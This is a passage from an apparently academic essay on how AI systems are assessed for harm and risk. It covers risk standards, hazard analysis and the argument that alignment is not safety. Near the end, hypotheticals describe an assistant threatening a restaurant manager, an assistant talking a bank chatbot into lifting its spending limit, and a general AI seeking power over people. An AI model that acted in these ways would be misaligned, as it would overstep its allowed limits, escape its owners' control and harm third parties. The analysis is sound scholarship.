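Beckers and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that is carrying Bob along a highway when it detects a stationary car, eight seconds from impact. Its designers allow ten seconds for a driver to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, though much less severely than if it had hit the stationary car. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that steering into the fence was right. Bob says that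 he would have swerved around the stationary car if the system had alerted him. If alerting him was an option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options to count, and the definition doesn't settle who is right.

The two groups have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, there is no harm under Richens and colleagues' formula, because it compares the doctor's action with itself. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and needn't be what the doctor ought to do. To determine whether the drug harmed the patient, they would compare it with no drug.

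Richens and colleagues think the rival definition finds too much harm. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment 1, 16 would have survived with treatment 2, so by that definition treatment 1 harmed them. But it left none of them worse off than no treatment would have. They also describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sniper then shoots. Had the officer tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. If one holds fixed that the other sniper didn't fire, the officer's inaction caused the death. That seems wrong, although the same step gave the right answer about the drone.

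I think Richens and colleagues' definition suits the assessment of AI systems better, because an assessor usually wants to know what changed when an organisation introduced a system. But under either definition, someone has to choose a comparison. Beckers and colleagues describe software that detects brain tumours more accurately than people do overall, but misses one that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. The family compares the software with a human, who would probably have seen the tumour. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. An assessor who reports that the software "caused no harm" without naming the comparison has implicitly accepted the hospital's.

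### Which harms belong to AI safety

People also disagree about which harms "AI safety" should cover. Habli defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", so its scope depends heavily on what counts as harm. Safety engineers have traditionally focused on physical injury, followed by damage to property, and have more recently added psychological harm and damage to the environment. Habli is wary of stretching the term to cover discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democracy. But he thinks these are serious whether or not they are called safety issues, and that safety assessors should consider them where they are causally relevant.

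In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) would also add psychological harm to the conventional physical kind. They point to social media, where evidence and debate about psychological risks led to new regulation. But they would leave out systemic harms, such as AI systems reinforcing existing inequalities, because current safety methods can't handle them in practice. An engineer can trace how a misread sign leads to a broken leg and add a safeguard between the two. If millions of chatbot answers gradually make a society less equal, there is no single hazardous event to trace and no obvious place for a safeguard.

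This distinction is difficult to maintain, however. The cost-prediction software discriminated against Black patients by denying extra medical help to those who were seriously ill. A safety engineer who left discrimination to someone else could have missed this threat to the patients' physical health. European law avoids this particular problem by covering harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

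*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) takes the broadest view. It argues that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. It rejects two narrower conceptions. One reserves the term for catastrophic risks, such as the risk that future systems will threaten human survival. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

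Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that small and large harms often have the same causes. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training data contained such things. Studying the two separately would hide the connection. They also worry that if "safety" refers only to future catastrophes, companies can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Some researchers may fear that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, although they suspect that it wouldn't.

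Their practical argument compares three research communities. One chooses projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and the other two do the same but exclude some projects in advance. The first is bound to look best. It is much less certain that a real field would choose so wisely just because it had adopted a broader definition of safety. Funders could also compare projects on their merits without calling all of them "safety".

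Even under this broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions of power and legitimacy outside AI safety, along with justice for people whom AI has already harmed and efforts to make life better through AI. A question of legitimacy arises, for example, when someone objects that a company had no right to let a machine decide about them, even if the decision did them no harm.

Those who argue for a narrow term and those who argue for a broad one are partly answering different questions. Fearnley and colleagues ask which harms safety engineers can assess with their current methods, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what a field of research should study. Researchers can study how chatbots affect inequality long before any engineer can certify that a particular chatbot won't increase it. The narrower term is more honest on a certificate, as long as the certificate lists the harms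 that the assessor checked, because a chatbot that has never caused a physical injury may still have made some of its users miserable.

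## Risk, and how it is estimated for a stated use

After listing the harms to look for, an assessor has to estimate the risk of each one. However, many organisations follow standards in which risk doesn't depend on how likely and how severe the harm is. Under those standards, a system that is almost certain to hurt people can count as low risk.

### Two official definitions

ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to the notes to this definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk*, an effect is any deviation from the expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. If a hospital expects new triage software to shorten the average stay by 10 minutes, the chance that it shortens stays by 20 minutes is a risk, and so is the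 chance that it lengthens them.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) applied this definition to AI in the guidance standard ISO/IEC 23894. In the European edition, *Information technology* (2024), ISO/IEC present risk management as a way to create and protect value, and they expect AI to bring risks with both good and bad consequences for an organisation's objectives. They acknowledge in a note that some other standards use "risk" only for possible bad outcomes, and that the difference often confuses people trying to follow the standards.

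Guide 51 is one of the documents that look only at bad outcomes. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Article 3(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the same definition. So does *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), a draft standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released to help companies comply with the Act.

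The two definitions can give very different results for the cost-prediction software. Suppose a health system wants to know next year's spending, and the software predicts it to within 1%. The health system also knows that the software passes over 200 seriously ill patients a year, and it has set aside $50,000 for their complaints. It expects these outcomes, so very little is uncertain and its objectives are safe. The risk is therefore low under ISO 31000, but it is high under Guide 51, because the software is almost certain to do serious harm.

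The definitions can also differ in the other direction. For example, a restaurant's booking assistant that offers every caller a 50% discount may bankrupt the owner without injuring anyone.

Someone who prefers ISO 31000 can reply that a decent health system also has the objective of not neglecting sick people. Under that objective, what happens to the 200 patients counts as a large negative effect. ISO/IEC encourage this approach by asking organisations to consider how AI affects fairness, privacy, safety and human rights, and to consult people outside the organisation. They also suggest assessing how risk is transferred when an AI system replaces an older one, which would include transfers from the hospital to its patients.

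But this is only guidance, and each organisation still chooses its own objectives. The patients' protection depends on whether someone else has put them on a list. Risk in the ISO 31000 sense therefore resembles alignment, since both compare what happens with what somebody wants. An assessor who reads that a system is "low risk" should find out whose objectives the writer meant, as they would for a claim that the system is aligned.

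In the slide presentation *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), European Commission officials explain that the AI Act uses the harm-based definition of risk because it matches Guide 51 and the EU's other product laws, which cover goods such as machinery, medical devices and toys. They contrast it with the "effect of uncertainty" and list the definition of risk among the points on which ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't fit the Act. Another is that the standard focuses more on organisations than on products.

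This is mainly an argument from consistency. The Act is meant to protect people from the harmful effects of AI systems, and a definition that counts their injuries only if they disrupt a company's plans would serve that purpose badly. The argument doesn't prove that the harm-based definition is better for every purpose, since a company deciding whether to invest in AI has good reason to consider gains as well as losses.

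The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes damage to property or the environment when that damage can affect one of those three. A restaurant owner assessing risks to the business would therefore need other guidance.

The standard is not yet final. CEN and CENELEC put it out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the catalogue entry for their *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has a comment period from 11 September to 11 November 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, with comments left for the next version. If they do so for prEN 18228, objections may not change the text until that version.

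Companies that follow a European standard are presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU AI Act once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The first AI standard to be cited covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The Act's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

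### A hazard analysis, step by step

Neither definition includes a method for finding a system's risks. Khlaaf adapts one from the American military standard MIL-STD-882E. In 2022, she and several colleagues wrote new severity categories for language models, but she thought their list of places to look for hazards was too general to guide a systematic search. Her 2023 version starts with a statement of where and how people will use the system.

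This statement is the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its makers have to say which roads and what weather they designed it for. Khlaaf extends the idea to other AI systems with five categories:

- **Application or domain** is the field of use, such as health, law or marketing.
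- **Users and agents** are the people involved, including those whose data trained the model and those who labelled the data.
- **Vector** is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, the model or the interface.
- **Protected characteristics** include race, age, disability and caste.
- **Assets** are things the organisation needs to protect, such as data, computing power, staff and money.

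The second category includes the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to supervise the system. Khlaaf wants assessors to specify what this person does. If a hospital says only that a nurse is involved, assessors cannot tell whether the nurse is there to catch errors, to reassure patients or to take the blame.

Next, the assessors list the hazards. They ask what could go wrong in each of the five categories, even those that don't look dangerous, and in combinations of categories. Khlaaf suggests splitting this work between people with different backgrounds, such as engineering, law, policy and security.

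Her examples show the need to look beyond a model's answers. In one, a calculation error sets a self-driving car's speed limit to a value that isn't a number, and the car accelerates out of control. In another, a company hires people to label hateful text so that a model can learn to recognise it, and the text attacks a labeller's own gender identity. The labeller may suffer lasting psychological harm before the company has released anything.

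A third example concerns software that looks at pictures of skin and identifies cancer. Khlaaf's entry for it reads roughly as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Some groups are missing or badly represented in the training data |
| Trigger | Someone uses the software on non-white skin |
| Application or domain | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
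| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Assets | Data |
| Possible effect | The software misses a cancer or classes it as benign |
| Hazard risk index | 2B |

The index in the last row combines ratings of severity and frequency. For severity, Khlaaf uses four categories, of which 1 is the worst:

| Category | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant damage to the environment |
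| 2, critical | Manipulation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; errors with serious consequences for many people |
| 3, major | Injury to a few people, or errors with serious consequences for them |
| 4, minor | Injuries or errors that cause no long-term harm |

Assessors rate the hazard's frequency from A to E (frequent, probable, occasional, remote, improbable) and combine the letter with the number for severity. A 1A hazard is catastrophic and frequent, and a 4E hazard is minor and improbable. Khlaaf rates the hazard from the skin-cancer software 2B, meaning critical and probable.

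Her other example is a language model whose biased answers harm some groups or favour others. She rates the severity as critical, because discrimination could injure several people or lead to serious errors for many. She rates the frequency as occasional, which she defines as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, or as happening several times. Critical is 2 and occasional is C, so the index is 2C. On these ratings the two hazards are equally severe, but the skin-cancer software should get attention first because its hazard is more frequent.

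After rating the hazards, the assessors look for ways to reduce them and then rate them again. Khlaaf leaves the fields for these steps blank for the skin-cancer software, but suppose it misses 15 of every 100 cancers on darker skin. The developer adds more pictures of darker skin to the training data, and in new tests the software misses 4 in 100. That falls within the range for "occasional", so the index improves from 2B to 2C. The severity stays the same, because a missed cancer is as dangerous as before.

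The clinic could also have a dermatologist check every mark on darker skin that the software classifies as benign. If the dermatologist finds 49 of every 50 cancers that the software missed, fewer than 1 in 1,000 remain undetected, and the index falls to 2D. The check becomes a safety requirement, which the clinic has to meet in addition to whatever it wants the software to do. The assessors then have to go back to the list, because the check could create new hazards. For example, patients with urgent problems may wait longer if the dermatologist has more pictures to look at.

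The Commission's presentation gives the order in which companies should choose such measures under the AI Act. They should first remove or reduce the risk through design where technically feasible, then add protective measures for what they can't eliminate, and finally inform and train the people who use the system. Retraining the skin-cancer software comes first and the dermatologist second. A warning that the software works poorly on dark skin comes last, which seems right, since a warning doesn't help find the cancers.

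### Why the use has to be stated

Khlaaf's entry for biased answers leaves out the language model's intended use, which makes the rating hard to check. A biased answer may be mildly annoying in an app that suggests names for pets, but in software that advises managers on whom to dismiss, it could lead to people losing their jobs.

A model's risk can differ greatly between uses even if it makes the same mistakes in each. Suppose a language model summarises documents and leaves out something important in 1 summary in 100. One company uses it for football reports, and two hospitals use it to write instructions for patients going home. In the hospitals, 1 in 5 omissions concerns a medicine the patient could die without. In one hospital, a pharmacist checks the instructions and catches 95% of these omissions.

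| Use | Result of an omission | Frequency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football reports | A fan doesn't learn who scored | 1 in 100 | 4C |
| Patient instructions, unchecked | A patient may die | 1 in 500 | 1C |
| Patient instructions, checked by a pharmacist | A patient may die | 1 in 10,000 | 1D or 1E |

If each hospital discharges 50,000 patients a year, the first sends home about 100 with dangerous instructions and the second about 5. The pharmacist has made the system 20 times safer in this respect without changing the model. Someone who tested only the model would find an error rate of 1% in all three cases and learn almost nothing about the danger to patients.

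Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. She argues that without a stated use, assessors face so many possible applications that they can't evaluate the risks at all. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design under specific requirements rather than vehicles in general.

Developers of general-purpose models may object that they can't assess thousands of uses, many of which they have never heard of. They may add that some problems occur whatever the use. A model that reveals private data from its training may do so whether it is summarising football reports or medical notes, and it would be wasteful for every customer to discover this separately. Khlaaf accepts that a risk can apply in several domains, but points out that its source and consequences can differ between them. The two positions are partly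 compatible, because a developer can measure how often a model reveals private data, and each customer can work out what would happen to the people concerned. But the customer needs enough information about the model to do so and, as Habli observed, often doesn't have it.

A company may also state the use too narrowly. Suppose it writes "not for medical use" in the manual of its summarising software, but its advertisement shows a nurse using the software at a patient's bedside. Under prEN 18228, the intended purpose includes what the provider says in its sales materials, so the advertisement counts. The provider also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether deliberate or accidental. Even without the advertisement, the company could easily foresee that a tired doctor will paste a patient's notes into the software.

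### Deciding how much risk to accept

To decide whether to use software with an index of 2C, a hospital also has to judge which combinations of severity and frequency are acceptable. People can disagree about this even when they agree about the facts. One hospital might accept 5 sets of dangerous instructions a year because its doctors used to write 20. Another might accept none that a second pharmacist could have caught.

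The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure, make the same estimate and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. This flexibility is reasonable in a standard that covers everything from toys to medical devices, because a risk worth taking to treat cancer would be unacceptable in a toy. But a company can conform to the standard without showing that its system is safe by any criteria except its own, and the patients who bear the risk may have had no say in those criteria.

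Developers should at least set the criteria for acceptable risk before they see the test results. Otherwise, a company that finds dangerous errors in 1 case in 500 can claim that its limit was 1 in 400. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance.

The draft also has a separate process for the overall residual risk, which is what remains from all the hazards together. Each hazard may look acceptable on its own while the total does not. Suppose a system has 10 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a patient. The chance that at least one of them does so is

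$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1 in 100. A provider who compared each hazard with a limit of 1 in 500 would approve all 10 and end up with a system five times as dangerous as that limit.

### Where the ratings come from

All this depends on assessors knowing how often things go wrong. Ordinary software has no failure rate comparable to that of a machine part, so engineers instead decide how rarely a protective function may fail when needed. The stricter this target, the more rigorous the methods they use to design and check the software.

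This works less well for AI models. Many of the checking methods don't yet have an equivalent for them, and a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem outside the scope of her paper. Her ratings of "probable" and "occasional" therefore illustrate the method and are not based on measurements.

Testing helps, but showing that an error is rare takes many tests. Suppose an assessor wants to show that a model makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, which would take it below "occasional". If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent tests would be $0.999^n$. This falls to 5% only when $n$ reaches about 3,000, so even 3,000 tests without a dangerous error leave some doubt.

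The tests must also resemble real use, which is often the harder condition to meet. The skin-cancer software might pass 3,000 tests on pale skin and then misdiagnose the first patient with dark skin. A stated use helps with this too, because the assessor can use it to identify which patients the test cases must represent.

The categories are also coarse. Hazards with probabilities of 9 in 100 and 2 in 1,000 are both "occasional", although the first is 45 times as likely. If both are critical, both get 2C, and the index provides no basis for dealing with one before the other. A small change in the estimate can move a hazard near a boundary into a different category.

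The risk rating also depends on whether the assessor counts missed cancers per cancer or per picture. In the example above, the skin-cancer software missed 15 of every 100 cancers on darker skin, which I called probable. But if only 1 mark in 50 is a cancer, the software misses a cancer in 3 of every 1,000 pictures of darker skin, which is occasional. The same software could therefore get 2B counted per cancer, or 2C counted per picture.

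Khlaaf's definition of "occasional" can give conflicting results for a widely used system. An error that occurs in 1 answer in 10,000 is too rare to meet the definition's numerical threshold. But a chatbot that gives a million answers a day will make that error about 100 times a day, and the definition also includes anything that will happen several times. Assessors can avoid this confusion by reporting how many people they expect to be harmed in a given period, along with the risk index.

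Severity involves judgment too. Khlaaf rates a missed skin cancer as critical, presumably because it is a serious error that may affect many people. But skin cancer can kill, and death is classed as catastrophic, so another assessor could reasonably change her rating from 2B to 1B.

### Rights that resist scoring

Some harms don't fit on the scale. Khlaaf's severity categories include discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm. Suppose a letting agent's software rejects a man because of his ancestry, and the same afternoon he finds a nicer flat for less money. The software discriminated against him, but he wasn't injured and is arguably better off, so it isn't clear which category his case belongs in, if any.

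European product law has a similar difficulty. According to the European Commission, harm in other product laws normally means injury or damage, but the AI Act doesn't define harm and also covers risks to fundamental rights. The draft standard uses the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes breaches of obligations that protect those rights, whether or not anyone is injured. Under that definition, the man's rejection could be a serious incident even though he ended up with a better flat.

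Setting an acceptable frequency is just as awkward. A company can sensibly aim for fewer than one injury in 100,000 uses of a machine, but it would sound very strange for a letting agent to announce that it accepts unlawful discrimination against one applicant in 100,000. Yet no software that handles millions of applications will be free of such errors, so the company still needs a way to decide when it has done enough. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, which also discusses how the protection of those rights varies. But a letting agent who follows it would still have to explain to a rejected applicant why his case was within the limits, and a very low probability is unlikely to satisfy him.

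### When every part works

A list of hazards can also miss accidents that are not caused by a single faulty part. Khlaaf therefore recommends adding other techniques, including system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to examine behaviour that emerges when the parts of a complex system interact. In STPA, which comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, analysts treat safety as a problem of control. They look for ways the people and machines meant to keep a process safe could fail to do so, even if they all work as designed.

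An analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In an emergency department that uses triage software, one loss is the death of a patient, and one hazard is that a seriously ill patient waits too long. The analyst then diagrams who controls what and what information they receive in return. Managers set the software's thresholds, the software recommends a level of urgency, the nurse decides the level, and measurements of the patient's condition go back to the nurse and the software.

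The analyst next asks how each action in the diagram could be dangerous. Someone might need the action and not get it, or it might do damage when it is taken. It could come too early, too late or in the wrong order, and an action that takes time could stop too soon or go on too long. Finally, the analyst looks for the circumstances in which any of these problems might occur.

Suppose a woman arrives with mild chest pain and normal vital signs. The software recommends level 3, which is correct on the information it has, and the nurse agrees. The department then fills up, and the woman gets worse in the waiting room. The software would recommend level 2 if it had her new blood pressure, but nobody measures it. The nurse assumes the software will raise an alarm if anything changes, but the software can't detect a change without new measurements. The move to level 2 therefore comes dangerously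 late, even though no part of the system has failed.

The hospital could test the software on thousands more patients on arrival without discovering this problem. It could fix the problem by requiring someone to measure waiting patients' vital signs every half hour and enter them into the software. More accurate predictions wouldn't help the woman unless someone entered her new blood pressure.

STPA doesn't need failure rates to find such a scenario, which makes it attractive for AI. But it doesn't estimate how often the scenario will occur, so the hospital still has to judge which problems to fix first and how much risk to accept. Leveson has proposed using STPA to improve risk matrices, and assessors can use the two together. The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the diagram. An analyst who leaves out the ambulance crews won't notice that a crew measured the woman's blood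 pressure on the way to the hospital and had nowhere to enter it.

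## The argument that alignment is not safety

The woman with chest pain got worse in the waiting room while the software, the nurse and the managers all did what the hospital expected of them. Khlaaf's argument that alignment is not safety starts from the possibility of such accidents. The security company Trail of Bits published it in March 2023, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. It takes up little more than a page and runs roughly as follows:

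1. Value alignment means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values.
2. What stakeholders want from a system is a matter of their subjective values, so value alignment is a kind of system requirement.
3. A system can harm people by meeting its requirements as well as by failing to meet them.
4. Showing that a system does what people want therefore doesn't show that it is safe.
5. Alignment isn't a part of safety either.

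### Changing lanes

Khlaaf illustrates the difference with two requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose the car is doing 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, and needs to move into a lane where a van is coming up behind at a legal 14 metres per second. The car moves over when the van is 10 metres behind it. The van's driver takes a second to react, which uses up 6 of the 10 metres. To avoid a collision, the driver then has to brake at

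$$\frac{6^2}{2 \times 4} = 4.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

or more than twice the limit. The car has met its system requirement and broken its safety requirement. It should have waited for a gap of at least 15 metres, which would leave 6 metres for the driver to react and 9 metres to brake at 2 m/s². If no such gap appears before the junction, the car has to miss its turn. It then meets the safety requirement but not the system requirement, and its passenger gets home a few minutes late.

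The system requirement comes from wanting to get somewhere, while the safety requirement comes from asking how a lane change could cause a crash, which is the kind of hazard analysis Khlaaf recommends. Engineers who worked only on the system requirement would build a car that got into the right lane more and more reliably, even when that meant pulling in front of a van.

Meeting this one safety requirement doesn't make the car safe. For example, the requirement doesn't cover a speeding van, even though a crash could kill the van's driver.

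### Whether alignment is a requirement

Khlaaf takes her definition of value alignment from *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), a paper on how a person can test whether a robot shares their values. The paper quotes the definition from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), where it covers only "highly autonomous AI systems". Khlaaf drops the words "highly autonomous", so her version also covers triage assistants and skin-cancer software, which makes it more useful to assessors.

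The Asilomar list, the source of the definition, has separate principles for safety, value alignment and risks, so it doesn't equate them. Examples of equating alignment with safety are easier to find in research on training. Smart and colleagues describe three assumptions behind the common practice of aligning models with people's preferences, one of which is that this is a sound way to make AI safe.

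Brown and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, which helps to show what Khlaaf has in mind. They represent a person's values as a reward function $R$, which gives a score to each situation the robot can be in. A robot that follows policy $\pi$ is "ε-value aligned" if, in every situation $s$,

$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon$$

Here $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the robot's expected total score from that situation onwards, with later scores usually counting for less, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the expected total under the best possible policy. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the robot is exactly aligned. But if the car's owner gives points for arriving on time and none for van drivers' comfort or survival, a car that cuts in front of the van can be exactly aligned with its owner.

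The claim that alignment is a system requirement is less convincing when the target is what is morally right. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that philosophers discover the true moral theory and developers build it into every AI system. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back. The theory requires robots always to help those in greatest need rather than run errands for well-off people, so the robot has gone to dig wells and weave mosquito nets. It matches its moral target perfectly but doesn't do what the Joneses wanted.

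Even so, the developers decided that the robot had to follow the theory, and in that sense the theory is one of its requirements. Khlaaf's claim holds if a requirement is anything that developers decide a system must do, but it is open to doubt if a requirement has to express what the customers want.

### Harm from systems that work

There is good evidence that software can meet its requirements and still hurt people. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes Leveson's 2012 judgment that nearly all serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of how well a model tells two classes apart, describes accidents like the one in the waiting room, where every component follows its specification.

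This evidence supports Khlaaf less than it seems to, because she doesn't distinguish between meeting a specification and meeting the intent behind it. Engineers who write a flawed requirement don't usually intend the accident that follows. A defender of alignment can say that the software was misaligned because it matched the specification but not the intention, and that the remedy is a better specification.

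A system can cause harm even when it does what people intended. The people behind it may want the harm or not care about it, like a car owner who doesn't mind frightening van drivers. They may also have failed to think of it. The hospital got the software it wanted, which judged patients correctly on the information the software had. If the hospital had set this target in advance, the woman's deterioration in the waiting room doesn't make the software misaligned. So Khlaaf is right that showing a system does what people want doesn't show that it is safe.

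Her further conclusion, that alignment isn't part of safety, doesn't follow from this. Good brakes are part of what makes a car safe, even though they aren't enough on their own. A better reason for her conclusion is that a lot of alignment, such as getting into the right lane on an empty road, has nothing to do with harm. That shows that alignment as a whole isn't part of safety, though some of the things developers align systems to do, such as not helping people build bombs, may be.

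### If the target is everything people value

One can object that Khlaaf's argument addresses too narrow a form of alignment. People value not being hurt, so a system aligned with everything they value would already avoid harm. A self-driving car aligned in this way, for example, would let a van go first because neither the car's owner nor the van's driver wants a crash.

Khlaaf replies that AI systems need risk assessment and extra oversight however good the intent is, even if the developer has made preventing harm part of the target, because they are complex, operate at a large scale and fail in ways nobody yet knows about. This is a good answer to a developer who says its model doesn't need a hazard analysis because it is trained to be harmless. Aircraft manufacturers also intend no harm to their passengers, and they still analyse hazards. Khlaaf also complains that some people call a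 system inherently value-aligned because humans labelled its data or corrected its answers, and then neglect other safety measures.

But Khlaaf's reply concerns what people can build and check. The objection can also be about a system that matches everything people value. Such a system may be impossible to build or recognise, but that doesn't show that it would be unsafe. If it did something that people found unacceptable, it would by definition have departed from their values. Her reply therefore answers the practical form of the objection but not the conceptual form.

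One better reply to the conceptual form is that a system with good values may still not know the relevant facts. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. As far as anyone knows, this is harmless. But a pathogen that relies on a very similar interaction may already be spreading unnoticed, and the same work could help someone make it more dangerous. A system that shares all our values could still do this work because it doesn't know about the pathogen.

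Another reply is that a system may have no good options. Brown and colleagues compare a robot with the best it could do in its environment. If a car's brakes fail on a steep hill above a crowded junction, the best it can do may be to steer into a wall. By this standard, a car that does so is exactly aligned with its passengers' values, but the brake failure may still seriously injure or kill them.

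Real systems will also match their target only approximately, and a small average error can hide rare disasters. Suppose a smooth trip scores 1 point and a fatal crash scores −10,000. One car leaves slightly too little room when it changes lanes, which adds a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash to each trip and lowers its average score by about 0.01 points. Another car plays music its passengers don't much like, which also lowers its score by 0.01 points. Both are $\epsilon$-value aligned for an $\epsilon$ of just over 0.01, but over 100 million trips the first car will cause about 100 extra fatal crashes.

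The objection is therefore correct about a system that has complete values, knows all the relevant facts, always has an acceptable option and never falls short of its target. If only such a system counted as "aligned", alignment would be sufficient for safety, but an assessor could never call any system aligned.

Some definitions of misalignment include harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. "Knowingly" here covers any harm whose cause lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle have predicted it. Even under this definition, a system can hurt someone without being misaligned. For example, if a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, but nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

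### Safety as one aim of alignment

Baum treats safety as one of several things that a system can be aligned with. To say what kind of alignment one means, on his account, one has to specify three things:

- **The aim** is the kind of standard the system should meet, such as safety, ethics, the law or the user's intent.
- **The scope** is either the outcome or the way the system brings it about.
- **The constituency** is whoever the standard comes from, which may be one person or a whole society.

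In his example, Peter asks an AI assistant called Adam to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. Adam gets the table, but may have done so by threatening the shift manager. If it did, and Peter approves, Adam is aligned with Peter in both outcome and execution but has seriously violated the standards of Peter's society.

Baum's view is compatible with Khlaaf's. She denies that alignment is part of safety, whereas Baum makes safety part of alignment. Both can be true if alignment also includes aims other than safety. Baum also agrees that a system can meet one aim and miss another, which is most of what Khlaaf's argument requires.

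Baum and Khlaaf disagree about what safety is. Baum calls a system safe to the extent that it resists harmful malfunctions in the settings that its makers intend or can foresee. He imagines CritIs, an AI system designed to find and exploit weaknesses in power grids and other vital services. Terrorists use it to cause widespread harm, but it never malfunctions, so Baum counts it as perfectly safe. For Khlaaf, safety must also cover harm to others that arises from the intent itself, so CritIs is about as unsafe as a system can be. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* is closer to Baum, since it calls a system safe if it is unlikely to contribute to "unplanned" harms, and the harms in the CritIs example are planned.

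Baum argues that if safety depended on good purposes, nobody could call a system safe without taking a moral position. In his example, two countries fight an unjust war with robots that follow the laws of war almost flawlessly, and he wants to be able to call the robots safe and the war wrong. But an assessor can count the people a weapon is likely to injure without deciding whether the war is just, so Khlaaf's definition doesn't create the problem Baum fears. Her definition also suits the public better, since few people who lost their electricity to CritIs would be reassured to learn that it was working properly.

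Even when the aim is safety, being aligned with it is not the same as being low risk. Baum measures alignment by the proportion of a system's behaviour that meets the standard. Two cars might each change lanes a million times. One breaks the braking rule 100 times, always by a tiny amount, while the other breaks it once and kills a cyclist. By Baum's measure, the car that killed the cyclist is better aligned with the rule. An assessor could choose a standard that gives more weight to severe harm, but would first have to work out which harms are likely and how severe they are, which is itself a risk assessment.

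Many researchers already mix the vocabularies of alignment and safety. The survey *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found 32 papers that define alignment in terms of safety constraints, such as reliably refusing harmful requests. These constraints often come from existing datasets, and researchers don't always check whether they suit the people who will use the system. A rule that a developer copies from a dataset isn't based on an analysis of how this system could hurt those people, so in Khlaaf's terms it is a system requirement, even if it is called a safety constraint.

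Laukkonen and colleagues call this approach "safety alignment" and point out that a model can satisfy every constraint and still cause subtle harm over long use. They add that as a system gains autonomy, it becomes harder to list everything the system shouldn't do.

### When a system's aims are the main danger

A barrier around roadworks protects the workers however badly a self-driving car reads signs, because the car can't get past it. A more autonomous system may be able to get around the limits placed on it. Suppose a bank limits an AI assistant to payments of $500 a day. Its owner can then lose at most $500 a day, whatever the assistant is trying to do. But if the assistant can persuade the bank's chatbot to raise the limit, the owner's money is safe only as long as the assistant doesn't try. The owner's likely loss then depends mainly on the assistant's aims.

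Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with goals its designers didn't want would have a reason to seek power over people, and it might be capable of taking it.

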